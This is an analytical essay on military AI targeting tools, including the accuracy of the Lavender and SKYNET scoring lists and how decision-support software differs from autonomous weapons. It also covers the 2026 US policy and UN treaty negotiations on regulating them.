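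The list's accuracy also depends on how common members are. If only 2,000 of the million adults belonged to the group, the original model would list 1,800 members and 9,980 other people, so about 85 per cent of those listed would not be members. An army that tests a model in a town with many fighters can't assume that its lists will be as reliable in places with fewer.

The length of the list depends on the threshold, the score above which staff list a person or pass the name on for action. With a given model, a lower threshold finds more members but also flags more of everyone else. The middle row below is the original example, and the other two use invented but plausible rates for the same model:

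| Threshold | Members listed | Others listed | Total names | Share who are not members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 (50%) | 980 (0.1%) | 10,980 | 9% |
| Middle | 18,000 (90%) | 9,800 (1%) | 27,800 | 35% |
| Low | 19,400 (97%) | 49,000 (5%) | 68,400 | 72% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 40,600 names, of which only 1,400 belong to members. About 97 per cent of the added names are therefore wrong, compared with 72 per cent of the whole list. A commander who asks for more names from the same model would get additions like these.

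The driver, with his score of 0.87, is on the list if the threshold is 0.85 and off it if the threshold is 0.90. A person has to choose the threshold. Calculation alone can't determine the right one, because it depends on how many members the army is willing to miss and how many civilians it is willing to list. Human Rights Watch cites reports that military officers set the threshold for Lavender.

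The right threshold also depends on what the list is for. An analyst may sensibly use a list that is 35 per cent wrong to decide whose file to read next, but it would be a terrible list of people to attack. If a person checks the list later, how many of the 9,800 they remove depends largely on whether they have evidence that the model did not use.

### SKYNET

In 2015 The Intercept published two sets of slides that Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in signals intelligence. The slides are about a programme called SKYNET and are one of the few public records of an intelligence agency scoring people on this scale.

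The slides from June 2012 in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) describe a search for couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The NSA knew of a handful and wanted to find other people who used their phones similarly. It scored about 55 million phones that it had seen in Pakistan but not outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. The analysts used metadata, such as where a phone had been and which other phones it had contacted, rather than what anyone said. The other presentation there lists behaviour they looked for, including trips between Peshawar and Lahore, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, and phones that only received calls.

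To test the method, the analysts used seven known courier phones (strictly, seven pairings of a phone number with a SIM card). They removed one at a time, trained a model on the rest, and checked whether it could find the removed phone among 100,000 random Pakistani phones. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a courier, which is reasonable when couriers are so rare. With the threshold set so that the model missed half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the other phones.

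To find more examples, the analysts then searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile phones with "interesting" travel patterns. With these added, the false-positive rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that a false-positive rate of 0.18 per cent across 55 million phones would wrongly flag about 99,000 of them. The improved model's rate of 0.008 per cent would still wrongly flag 4,400. If 100 of the phones belonged to couriers, the improved model would correctly flag 50 of them, and about 99 per cent of the 4,450 phones on its list would not belong to couriers.

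The rates are also based on very little data. In a sample of 100,000 phones, 0.008 per cent is eight phones, and the analysts had only seven known couriers for measuring how many the model missed. The table of results (easier to read in the copy on the website of the ACLU, a civil liberties group) also gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when a model puts the true couriers nearer the top of its list. This fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14 when the analysts added the new examples, so the model did not improve on every measure.

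Since the analysts had picked the extra phones partly for their travel, the model was bound to give travellers higher scores. Patrick Ball, a data scientist quoted by Boing Boing (2016), warned that a model like this will "totally overlook" terrorists who differ statistically from the ones in its training data. A courier who stayed in one city and passed messages to visitors would probably have received a low score.

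Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already under NSA surveillance, compared with fewer than one in a random selection of 500. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track. High scores did match the agency's earlier suspicions far more often than chance would explain, which is some evidence for the method. But the NSA can monitor a phone for many reasons, and the comparison doesn't support the high scores of the other 479 phones.

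The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, the head of Al Jazeera's Islamabad office. His slide labels him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and as an Al Jazeera employee. Zaidan, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden, "absolutely" denied belonging to either group when The Intercept (2015) asked him. The press-freedom group CPJ (2015) objected to treating a respected reporter's legitimate newsgathering as evidence of terrorism, since journalists in Pakistan routinely interview the Taliban and other militants.

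Zaidan's label does not seem to have come from SKYNET. The slide includes his number on a terrorism watch list, so The Intercept inferred that the US government had identified him as a member before the model scored him. The model searched for phones that moved like a courier's, and a reporter who travels to meet militants may well carry a phone that fits that pattern. The score could therefore have described his phone's movements correctly even if the label was wrong. US officials would not explain why he was on the watch list. If the reason was his contact with militants, the watch-list entry and the score both came from his reporting, so neither confirmed the other.

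Nobody outside the government knows whether SKYNET scores led to any strikes. Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup titled their 2016 Ars Technica article *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, but the slides do not support a claim that strong. The slides describe the findings as preliminary, and one mentions a "human in the loop" who evaluates the travel reports and decides which matter most. According to Just Security, it is much more likely that people choosing targets used this kind of analysis as one source among several. But Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", so phone records played some part in US strikes. The NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used SKYNET's results, and may have refined or dropped the method after 2012.

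### Whether recombining old intelligence adds anything new

The IDF claims that Lavender gives analysts no information they could not otherwise learn, and there is a good argument for this. A score is calculated from records the army already holds, so an analyst with enough time could do the same calculation. Analysts have always drawn conclusions from scattered reports. Just Security sees no particular legal reason to treat SKYNET's analysis as inherently different from an informant's report, which can also be wrong. On this view, the important question is how much weight people give the result.

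This defends searching and collating, as long as the software has linked the right records, but not scores. No informant or intercepted caller had said that the driver was probably a member. His 0.87 depends on which members the army happened to find first, and a probability calculated from it would also depend on how large the army thinks the group is. Neither of those things is in the records about him. Just Security explains that this worries people because software can combine innocuous facts, such as sharing a phone or travelling to a nearby city, into a prediction about something much less innocent.

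Scale also matters. The NSA's staff could have examined any one of 55 million phones by hand, but not all of them. Without the model, most of the people it flagged would almost certainly never have come to an analyst's attention.

### Whether a list is harmless until someone acts on it

In the best version of this claim, Blanchard and Bruun write that when a decision-support tool wrongly presents a civilian as a threat, harm follows only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. The driver suffers little harm if an analyst reads his file, finds his delivery receipts and closes the case.

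A US court took a similar view of SKYNET. Zaidan sued the government because he believed that his score had put him on the "kill list". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (2018) explains that this is the informal name for the people whom the US government considers it may lawfully kill or capture. In *Zaidan v. Trump*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia assumed that Zaidan was on a SKYNET list of potential terrorists but dismissed his claim. The judge found no evidence that everyone on that list was also on the kill list, and Zaidan had not alleged that the United States had attacked anyone on the SKYNET list.

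In the same case, however, the government appeared to concede that being on the kill list would itself be a harm, or would show a substantial risk of one. That seems right, because a person whose killing the government has already approved is in danger before anyone launches a missile, while someone on a list of files to read may not be. So whether being on a list is itself a harm can depend on what the list is for.

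Officials can also act on a list without attacking anyone. The Intercept (2018) reported that the FBI's terrorist screening database, the source of the US no-fly list, listed about 680,000 people, some 280,000 of whom had no recognised link to a terrorist group. A federal judge declared the no-fly list unconstitutional and required the government to give people a better way to challenge their inclusion. Surveillance alone can harm a journalist like Zaidan if it frightens off sources.

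Human Rights Watch also objects that scoring a whole population creates suspicion about people whom nobody had accused of anything, even though the laws of war presume that a person is a civilian. The driver can't explain his visits to the workshop because he doesn't know he has a score, so he would need someone else to notice the innocent explanation.

Zaidan's co-plaintiff, the American journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem, said he had narrowly survived five air strikes in Syria in 2016. The judge initially let most of his case proceed but, according to the legal charity Reprieve, later ruled that the courts could not decide it because the government had invoked state secrets. Kareem never learned what the allegations against him were, if there were any, so he had no chance to correct them.

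Uncorrected errors can also affect other people. The NSA took new training examples from reports containing the word "courier", so someone an analyst had wrongly called a courier could, if they travelled enough, become an example used to find other suspects.

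## What makes a weapon system autonomous, and where analysts' tools fall

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon system, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. An analyst's database cannot fire on anything, so a false score or label in it can get someone killed only if a person or another system acts on it. The two are usually easy to tell apart, but this becomes harder when an army connects a database to a weapon, or when the person between them has very little to do.

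### Three definitions

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Under the 2023 version, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Sari, 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines such a weapon in almost the same words but also explains how it works. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, sensors measure something such as heat, shape or radio signals, and the weapon applies force if the reading fits a "generalized target profile", for example the shape and speed of a type of military vehicle.

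The third definition comes from the UN talks in Geneva, where government experts have worked on a text under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their chair's draft of June 2026, which Sari also quotes, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" even if its human operator does not intervene. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, the chair told delegates preparing for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In November that conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding.

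| | What the system does by itself | What "engage" means | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Selects and engages | Using force, as the US has described it in the UN talks | Weapons meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator selected |
| ICRC | Selects and engages | Applying force | Weapons that are autonomous only in other ways, such as navigating or locking on to a pre-defined target |
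| UN draft, June 2026 | Identifies, selects and engages | Carrying out an attack, in Sari's reading of the talks | Cases where the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group |

In all three definitions, "target" means whatever the weapon attacks, even if nobody has approved an attack on that particular person or object.

"Select" is the hardest of these words to define. Sari notes that there is no accepted account of what selecting a target involves, and that people always do part of it. The Israeli Harpy, for example, is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that searches an area for something to attack. Before launch, people choose the area and the category of target, which they define with a library of hostile radar signals. The Harpy then finds an individual radar whose signal matches and attacks it without anyone confirming the match.

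The Harpy is autonomous because it makes that last step from a category of target to an individual one. If a crew picks out one radar and fires a missile at it, the missile isn't autonomous, even though it steers itself towards the radar's emissions. If the crew widens the missile's settings so that it can hit any radar of the same class in a search area, it becomes much more like a Harpy.

The chair of the UN group gave a similar reading on the record just before the group adopted its text, according to a United Nations transcript. On this reading, personnel have determined a specific group of targets if they have identified a particular enemy formation, but not if they have only named a class of objects and the system selects which ones to attack. An order to hit "the four lorries now in the yard" would therefore keep a weapon outside the definition, while an order to hit "any lorry on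 this road tonight" would not.

Delegations at the UN talks argued at length over whether the definition should include the word "identify". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a week in 2025 when the chair's text mentioned only selecting and engaging. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that the chair later restored "identify" and added a paragraph for delegations who feared the word would narrow the definition. Their fear was reasonable, because fewer systems qualify when the definition requires them to do more unaided. If a soldier confirms that shapes on a screen are tanks and software does everything after that, an army could claim that its system doesn't identify targets and so isn't covered.

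The term "engage" has been less disputed. Sari found no delegation that wanted to make engagement an optional part of the definition, although delegations disagreed about whether a weapon has to be capable of killing. Software that ranks a building or sends its coordinates to a pilot does not engage anything, which is why the ICRC places decision-support tools outside the scope of its paper.

People design every weapon, decide what it should attack and switch it on, but the definitions cover only human intervention after activation. A supervisor who could stop an attack but doesn't need to approve it doesn't count as intervention either. Blanchard and Bruun explain that an operator may watch an autonomous weapon and keep the power to override it, as long as it can function without the operator's input. The ICRC says that almost all autonomous weapons have such a supervisor in practice.

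None of the definitions requires artificial intelligence. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships, entered service in 1980. It searches for incoming threats, tracks them, fires and checks whether it has hit, all without operator input during the engagement. The ICRC even counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. Sari disagrees because a mine reacts to whoever steps on it without comparing them to a profile. But a pressure plate also responds to a crude profile, anything heavy enough, so the difference between a mine and a Harpy seems to be one of degree. The question has little practical effect in the UN talks, since mines already have their own rules.

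Definitions are still disputed despite the UN text. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the definition is descriptive and does not bind future discussions. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's own definitions need an update.

### Carrying out a decision or informing one

Blanchard and Bruun compare autonomous weapons with analysts' tools in three ways relevant here, starting with where armies use them in the targeting cycle. Autonomous weapons operate only in the phase when forces carry out an attack. Decision-support tools can help in every phase, although using them to set a campaign's overall aims is probably still mostly an aspiration.

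This comparison doesn't always separate the two, because some tools also work during an attack, for example by tracking a vehicle or suggesting which aircraft should strike it. The second comparison distinguishes them better, because tools inform targeting decisions but don't carry them out as autonomous weapons do.

A commander who launches an autonomous weapon makes a general decision, such as to attack certain types of radar in one valley until dawn. The weapon then selects a particular radar and attacks it. A decision-support tool may identify a particular workshop or van, but a person decides whether to attack it.

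Armies also want autonomous weapons and decision-support tools for different reasons. The weapons can keep working where the enemy jams radio links or where sending soldiers would be too dangerous. The tools help people deal with more information than they can read.

The third comparison concerns how mistakes cause harm. Suppose the delivery driver who visits the furniture workshop loads long boxes of shelving into his van one evening, and a model trained to recognise rocket crews in drone video wrongly classifies the van as carrying rockets.

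If the model is part of an analyst's tool, it shows the analyst an alert. The analyst can replay the video and look up the van's owner. If the analyst still nominates the van as a target, a legal adviser or the commander may ask what is in the boxes. The driver is killed only if all of them accept the error and someone fires.

Suppose the army has installed the same model in a loitering munition, with instructions to attack vans that carry rockets. The model makes the same mistake, and the munition dives at the van without anyone looking up the owner. The driver's only protection is whatever limits people set before launch, such as permitted roads and hours, or a supervisor who notices in time and has a working link to the weapon.

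Blanchard and Bruun call the harm from the tool indirect and the harm from the weapon direct. The distinction affects what people must do to prevent harm. Before launching the munition, its users must foresee that boxes of shelving might look like rockets. Users of the tool don't have to predict the mistake, but they must notice it when it appears on the screen.

Indirect harm is not necessarily smaller. A rough formula shows why:

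wrongful attacks = outputs × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that people let through

A tool that suggests targets can lead to more wrongful attacks than an unsupervised weapon if it produces many more outputs, even when people catch most of its mistakes. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 suggestions, 10 per cent are wrong, and people let through a fifth of the wrong ones. They carry out 20 wrongful attacks. An unsupervised weapon with the same error rate that attacks 50 objects makes five.

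If reviewers let through every mistake, the tool's 1,000 suggestions lead to 100 wrongful attacks, as many as if no one had reviewed them. Blanchard and Bruun warn that when operators passively approve whatever the software recommends, an army is using its decision-support tool as a "de facto" autonomous weapon.

### The argument for a firm line

Those who want to keep the two categories firmly apart can make this argument:

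1. A person interprets what the tool shows.
2. That person can refuse to act on it.
3. Nothing fires unless that person acts.

A person decides to attack, so analysts' tools, like maps, are not weapons. Sari similarly describes the tools' outputs as "separated from kinetic action by at least one human decision-making layer".

Whether a person interprets the output depends on how much that person sees. An analyst who opens the drone video can form an opinion about the boxes, but an officer who receives only the words "van carrying rockets" and a map reference has only the software's interpretation to go on. Sari acknowledges that automation can leave a human decision open in some cases and reduce it to a confirmation in others.

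A supervised weapon such as the Phalanx can fire if its supervisor does nothing, whereas a tool's suggestion leads to an attack only if an officer approves it. The power to refuse doesn't distinguish the two, because the Phalanx's supervisor can also stop an attack. Requiring approval is an important protection, but it works only when the officer hesitates or doesn't respond. An officer ordered to clear the queue by noon may have the power to refuse a suggestion but no practical way to find a reason to do so.

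For the argument to work, "nothing fires unless that person acts" has to mean that somebody acts on each particular target, since somebody has to launch even an autonomous weapon. In that sense the premise is sound, and it is close to what all three definitions rely on. But it describes how an army has set up its equipment, which the army can change. Blanchard and Bruun mention experimental programmes that connect decision-support software to fire-control systems, so that the software can cue a weapon automatically.

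A tool of this kind is therefore not an autonomous weapon, but it's still possible that no one has thought carefully about the attack. Careful thought depends on whether a person really had something to interpret and a realistic chance to refuse, and an outsider can't learn that from a description of the software.

### The Patriot's two modes

The US Patriot air-defence missile system can operate as either a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon. In manual mode, it detects and selects an incoming aircraft or missile, and the operator decides whether to engage. In "auto-fire" mode, it engages without the operator. Blanchard and Bruun use this example to question whether a fixed division between the two categories is useful.

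The ICRC's definition covers weapons with modes that work autonomously, so it can be applied fairly easily to a weapon like the Patriot, which has both manual and automatic modes. The UN text is harder to apply. The chair recorded that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition, and that a system's purpose and primary function do not matter. On that reading, a Patriot seems to meet the definition even when its crew are using manual mode, because it is still capable of automatic fire. But the June draft also excluded cases where personnel determine the specific target. A crew in manual mode could say that they do this each time they fire, although they are choosing from targets the system has already selected.

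Classifying each use of the Patriot makes more sense than classifying the machine as a whole. Blanchard and Bruun suggest that governments look at the conditions under which a system works as a weapon or as an aid, and at who has the authority to change those conditions. For a Patriot battery, that means looking at who may switch on auto-fire and when.

### One click at a time

Suppose an officer reviews a queue of proposed strikes, each with a photograph, a two-line summary and buttons marked "approve" and "reject". None of the three definitions covers this system, because a person must approve each strike before it happens.

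But the officer probably does not select anything in the ordinary sense. Sari points out that selecting means choosing between alternatives. The officer sees one proposal at a time and never learns which others the software left out. The people who chose the software's data and threshold may have had more influence than the officer over who is attacked.

The analyst Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, quoted in Arab News' *‘A moral red line’?*, asks what supervision would ensure that an operator uses their own judgement and isn't a "rubber stamp". In the same article, the security expert Jean-Marc Rickli says that US forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in the 2026 war against Iran. One officer approving them all in a 12-hour shift would have had about 43 seconds for each target, while 20 officers sharing the work would have had more than 14 minutes. One therefore can't tell from the number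 of attacks how carefully people checked them without also knowing how many people reviewed the proposals, what evidence they opened and how often they said no.

Even if the officer approves everything, it is useful to keep calling the queue a decision-support tool. The army could improve the review by giving the officer more time or better evidence, without changing any weapon. But it would be misleading to cite the officer's click as proof that a person exercised judgement.

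### A drone with a list from a database

An army might load an attack drone with a list of 40 vehicles produced by a database. If officers have examined and approved each vehicle, people have determined the specific targets, so the drone falls outside the UN draft's definition of an autonomous weapon system even if it navigates to the vehicles by itself.

If nobody has examined the list, it is harder to say where the selection happened. The drone attacks only what is on the list, and the database can't attack anything, so neither looks like an autonomous weapon on its own. But the UN draft refers to a *combination* of weapons and "functionally integrated technological components", and Sari notes that either part may perform the relevant functions. If the database sends its list straight to the drone, the two together identify, select and attack targets without human intervention.

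An officer could break the automatic connection by copying the list onto a memory stick and carrying it to the drone. But if the officer hasn't read the list, it would be strange to say that they determined the 40 targets.

Autonomous weapons will probably often depend on lists and profiles made elsewhere. Sari thinks a weapon that carries out the whole selection process on board is unrealistic for now, because it would need computing power and intelligence comparable to those of a headquarters. The most frequently cited candidate is the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which a UN panel said had a "fire, forget and find" capability when forces used it in Libya in 2020. The panel's account does not establish that the drone developed and validated targets beforehand.

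A strike in Ukraine shows how hard it can be to tell what people chose and what software chose. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* recounts a New York Times investigation, which reported that operators directed the drone to the station and software then picked a specific object there, probably propane tanks. Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computer in the wreckage and software that appeared to use visual recognition.

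If the operators had already decided to attack the tanks, the software only helped the drone hit them, but it selected the target if they had sent the drone to the station to find something worth hitting. The wreckage can show what the drone was capable of, but investigators would also need to know what the operators had decided before they let the software take over.

### Reports that no person has edited

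Software can also write and send out an intelligence report without a person editing it. Suppose a mapping agency's program compares two satellite images of the furniture workshop, detects new vents in the roof and writes "probable rocket production". The report then goes to military databases automatically.

The report is a decision-support product, even though no person helped to write it. It is not an autonomous weapon under any of the definitions. It can't fire anything, and it may arrive weeks before anyone considers an attack.

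The danger arises if a second program uses the phrase "probable rocket production" to raise the delivery driver's score because he often visits the building. An officer would then receive his name and a high score. That officer would be the first person to assess any of this, and may assume that an analyst has already studied the roof. A person would still interpret the output, but that output would be one program's conclusion based on another program's conclusion.

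The agency could mark its report as machine-written, which would warn the first reader. The warning would help the officer only if every later database kept the marking when it copied the conclusion. The officer would also need access to the two satellite images, because the marking wouldn't show whether the new vents belong to a rocket factory or a spray-painting room.

### From a day to a second

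Imagine that the officer must approve every attack and that nothing fires otherwise. The software proposes the driver's van. At first the officer has a day to consider each case, but the army keeps shortening the time:

| Time available | What the officer could do about the van |
|---|---|
| A day | Order another drone flight and find out who employs the driver |
| An hour | Watch the original video and phone the analyst |
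| Ten minutes | Read the entry and check how old the sources are |
| A minute | Read the summary and look at one photograph |
| A second | Press the button or leave it alone |

As the three definitions are worded, the system's category doesn't change even if the officer spends only a second on each case, because the system can't attack the van until the officer presses the button.

By the end, however, the officer is clearly no longer exercising judgement. Suppose the officer has one second for each name on the earlier list of 27,800, of whom 9,800 do not belong to the armed group, and, with no time to read anything, rejects one name in ten at random. This removes 980 people who are not members and 1,800 who are. Of the 25,020 names left, 8,820 are wrong, which is still about 35 per cent, so the list is shorter but no more accurate.

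The point at which this happens varies with the kind of decision, because it depends on whether the officer has time to find anything that could change the answer. An air-defence operator may learn a good deal in ten seconds from the speed and direction of something approaching a ship, but an officer looking at a van for ten seconds won't learn whether its driver belongs to an armed group. Even an hour may not be enough if every available record came from the same mistaken source.

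In another version of the example, the officer again has the whole day, but the software announces that it will attack the van tomorrow unless the officer cancels. This system is autonomous under the definitions, because it can attack without further human action (unless deciding to stay silent counts as an intervention). Yet the officer has time to send a drone, discover that the boxes contain shelving and cancel the strike.

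If the army required the officer's approval but allowed only one second to give it, the system would no longer count as autonomous. The driver would probably be in more danger than before.

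## Which rules apply to analysts' tools and which to autonomous weapons

An officer who has one second to approve each strike protects hardly anyone, but the approval keeps the system outside most of the rules that governments have written for autonomous weapons. International humanitarian law applies either way, so the classification mainly affects what extra checks an army must make before it uses the software:

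| Rules | Autonomous weapon | Database or model that nominates targets |
|---|---|---|
| International humanitarian law | Binds the people who use it | Binds the people who use it |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Testing and usually a senior review | Normally exempt |
| Legal review of new weapons | Compulsory for parties to Additional Protocol I | Disputed |
| UN text of September 2026 | Within its scope, but the text isn't binding | Outside its scope unless the software and a weapon work as one system |

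### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The 2023 version of the directive applies to autonomous weapons and to "semi-autonomous" ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Both must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Commanders can exercise this judgment by deciding where, when and against what to use a weapon, so a person does not have to approve each attack. The directive sets no minimum level of judgment.

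Developers must test an autonomous weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to fool it. The weapon normally needs approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before forces receive it. The reviewers are the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Weapons like the Phalanx, which defend a crewed ship against sudden attacks under an operator's supervision, don't need the review.

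Software that only nominates targets normally falls outside the directive, which excludes systems that are not weapon systems. But some semi-autonomous weapons also point out possible targets to an operator or rank them, so nominating software does come under the directive when it is part of a weapon. The model from the earlier example, which looks for vans carrying rockets, could have any of three statuses:

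| Where the army installs the model | Status | What the directive requires |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst's computer | Not a weapon system | Nothing |
| The sights of an armed drone whose operator chooses the van | Semi-autonomous weapon | Human judgement and testing |
| A loitering munition that chooses the van itself | Autonomous weapon | Human judgement, testing and senior review |

It makes sense to be strictest about the munition, because nobody may be able to correct it after launch. But the analyst's tool can do more damage. In the earlier calculation, a tool that made 1,000 suggestions led to 20 wrongful attacks, while a munition with the same error rate made five. Under this directive, no senior official would have to review the tool's error rate before analysts started using it.

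A company's terms can leave the same gap. The AI company Anthropic wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to watch Americans, AP reports. Using a model to rank targets for an officer would not break the first condition. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use the technology in any way it considered lawful. Anthropic sued after the government tried to stop federal agencies from using its chatbot and to label the company a supply chain risk.

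### US policy in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, so the 2023 requirements may have changed.

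Congress has mostly asked for information. An earlier defence act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any change to the directive, and the act for fiscal 2026 requires it to report waivers. Neither provision requires a person to approve each target, and because both concern the directive, they don't cover most analysts' tools.

The military's targeting manual may matter more for those tools. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it (the newest public version dates from 2018). A new chapter describes an expected move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

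The legal consequences would depend on what the AI does. If it asks a drone for another photograph of the workshop, it is still a decision-support tool. If it starts an attack and the person monitoring it can only stop the attack, it is part of an autonomous weapon and needs the senior review. The chapter calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That statement describes present practice, so it can be true even if the manual is meant to prepare for something else.

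### Whether a database needs a weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that is developing or acquiring a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty binds only parties to the protocol. The United States, Israel and Turkey are not parties, although the US military reviews its weapons under its own policy.

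Autonomous weapons clearly need such a review. Blanchard and Bruun write that it is less clear whether decision-support tools need one, especially components such as critical software, and that states have not addressed the question systematically.

The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, makes the main argument for reviewing analysts' tools. It counts AI built into a weapon as a "means" of warfare, and AI that influences how forces use weapons as part of a "method". A scoring model can affect who dies at least as much as the choice of bomb does. In the earlier example, 9,800 of the 27,800 names on the list were wrong. A review of the list, unlike a review of the bomb alone, could find that attacking people simply because they are on it would be unlawful, but that analysts may use it to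 decide which files to read first.

One objection to reviewing these databases as weapons is that maps and weather forecasts also influence how forces use weapons, and nobody thinks they need a weapons review. Another is that a database changes every day, so a lawyer who approves it in March knows little about its records in June. Nearly every database also has some lawful use, so a reviewer can easily approve one without learning much about how the army will use it.

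These arguments are stronger against a vague review than against having a review at all. Lawyers could examine the procedure around the database, such as the threshold, the maximum age of a record and the evidence an analyst must open. The ICRC wants a new review whenever an army uses a tool in a new way or changes its function or effects. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold from the middle setting to the low one would lengthen the list from 27,800 names to 68,400, which looks like such a change. The ICRC also wants reviewers to consider how users behave, including automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny.

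The ICRC says that states are legally required to review tools that are part of a weapon system or of the process in which forces are expected to use one. For other tools that inform decisions to use force or detain people, it asks states to consider a review at least as good practice. By this test, a database from which officers choose targets probably needs a review, while software that orders spare parts does not.

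### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons take decisions by consensus. The convention's expert group met for 30 days over three years to write the September 2026 text. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates that besides the definition, the text covers human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk throughout a system's life, and accountability.

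According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft prohibited the use of lethal autonomous weapons if people could not anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It also called for tests in realistic and varied conditions. The ICRC thought the draft a strong enough basis for a treaty but asked to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It also asked to restore a rule from earlier drafts that would restrict the weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. A tank is much less likely to change its function than the civilian bus in the ICRC's example, which carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes it.

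The group changed the draft again before adopting it. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Panama regretted the loss of some practical guidance on exercising human judgement. France and the United States both listed the review of modified systems among the unfinished subjects, so the group has not settled when an army must re-examine a weapon after a software update, even an autonomous one.

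Before the review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to limit machines that can kill without human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Under the consensus rule, any one of the three could have blocked the proposal.

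The conference agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The expert group will also recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement", and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are fair, because governments have agreed to produce an instrument after more than a decade of discussion, but it may not be legally binding.

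Supporters of a treaty could pursue one outside the present process, which requires consensus. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, Anews reports. Some observers and former military officials told Cyprus Mail that states should be ready to consider an outside process. Such a treaty could be stricter, but the countries that make most autonomous weapons might not join it. South Africa, South Korea and India warned delegates against splitting the work between forums.

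Some governments think existing law is enough. Russia told delegates that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, that it had heard no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. According to a second United Nations transcript, Turkey joined the September consensus on the understanding that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard. It also opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

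These governments are right that attacking civilians is already illegal with any technology. But the law requires "feasible" precautions without specifying how long an officer must spend reviewing a file or how many errors a list may contain. If each army sets those standards for itself, as Russia proposes, outsiders will have trouble showing that they are too lax.

A new treaty on autonomous weapons might not settle such questions for analysts either, because it would probably not cover a database like Lavender as the IDF describes it.

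### Where governments could deal with analysts' tools

A separate General Assembly process covers military AI more broadly. Resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, supports the application of international law to military AI and asked the UN secretary-general to collect views on its opportunities and dangers. The ICRC wrote its 2025 submission in response. The Assembly later arranged informal discussions in Geneva for 2026. None of this has produced binding rules for decision-support tools, and Blanchard and Bruun noted in 2025 that no international forum was devoted to regulating them. They compare three ways forward:

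| Option | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Include the tools in the talks on autonomous weapons | Diplomats can use a decade of work on people and machines in targeting | The talks would cover only a few tools, or so many that discussion became superficial, and might neglect problems specific to AI |
| Start a process for the tools alone | It could also deal with surveillance, data and human rights | It needs time, money and new expertise, and its rules might contradict those for weapons |
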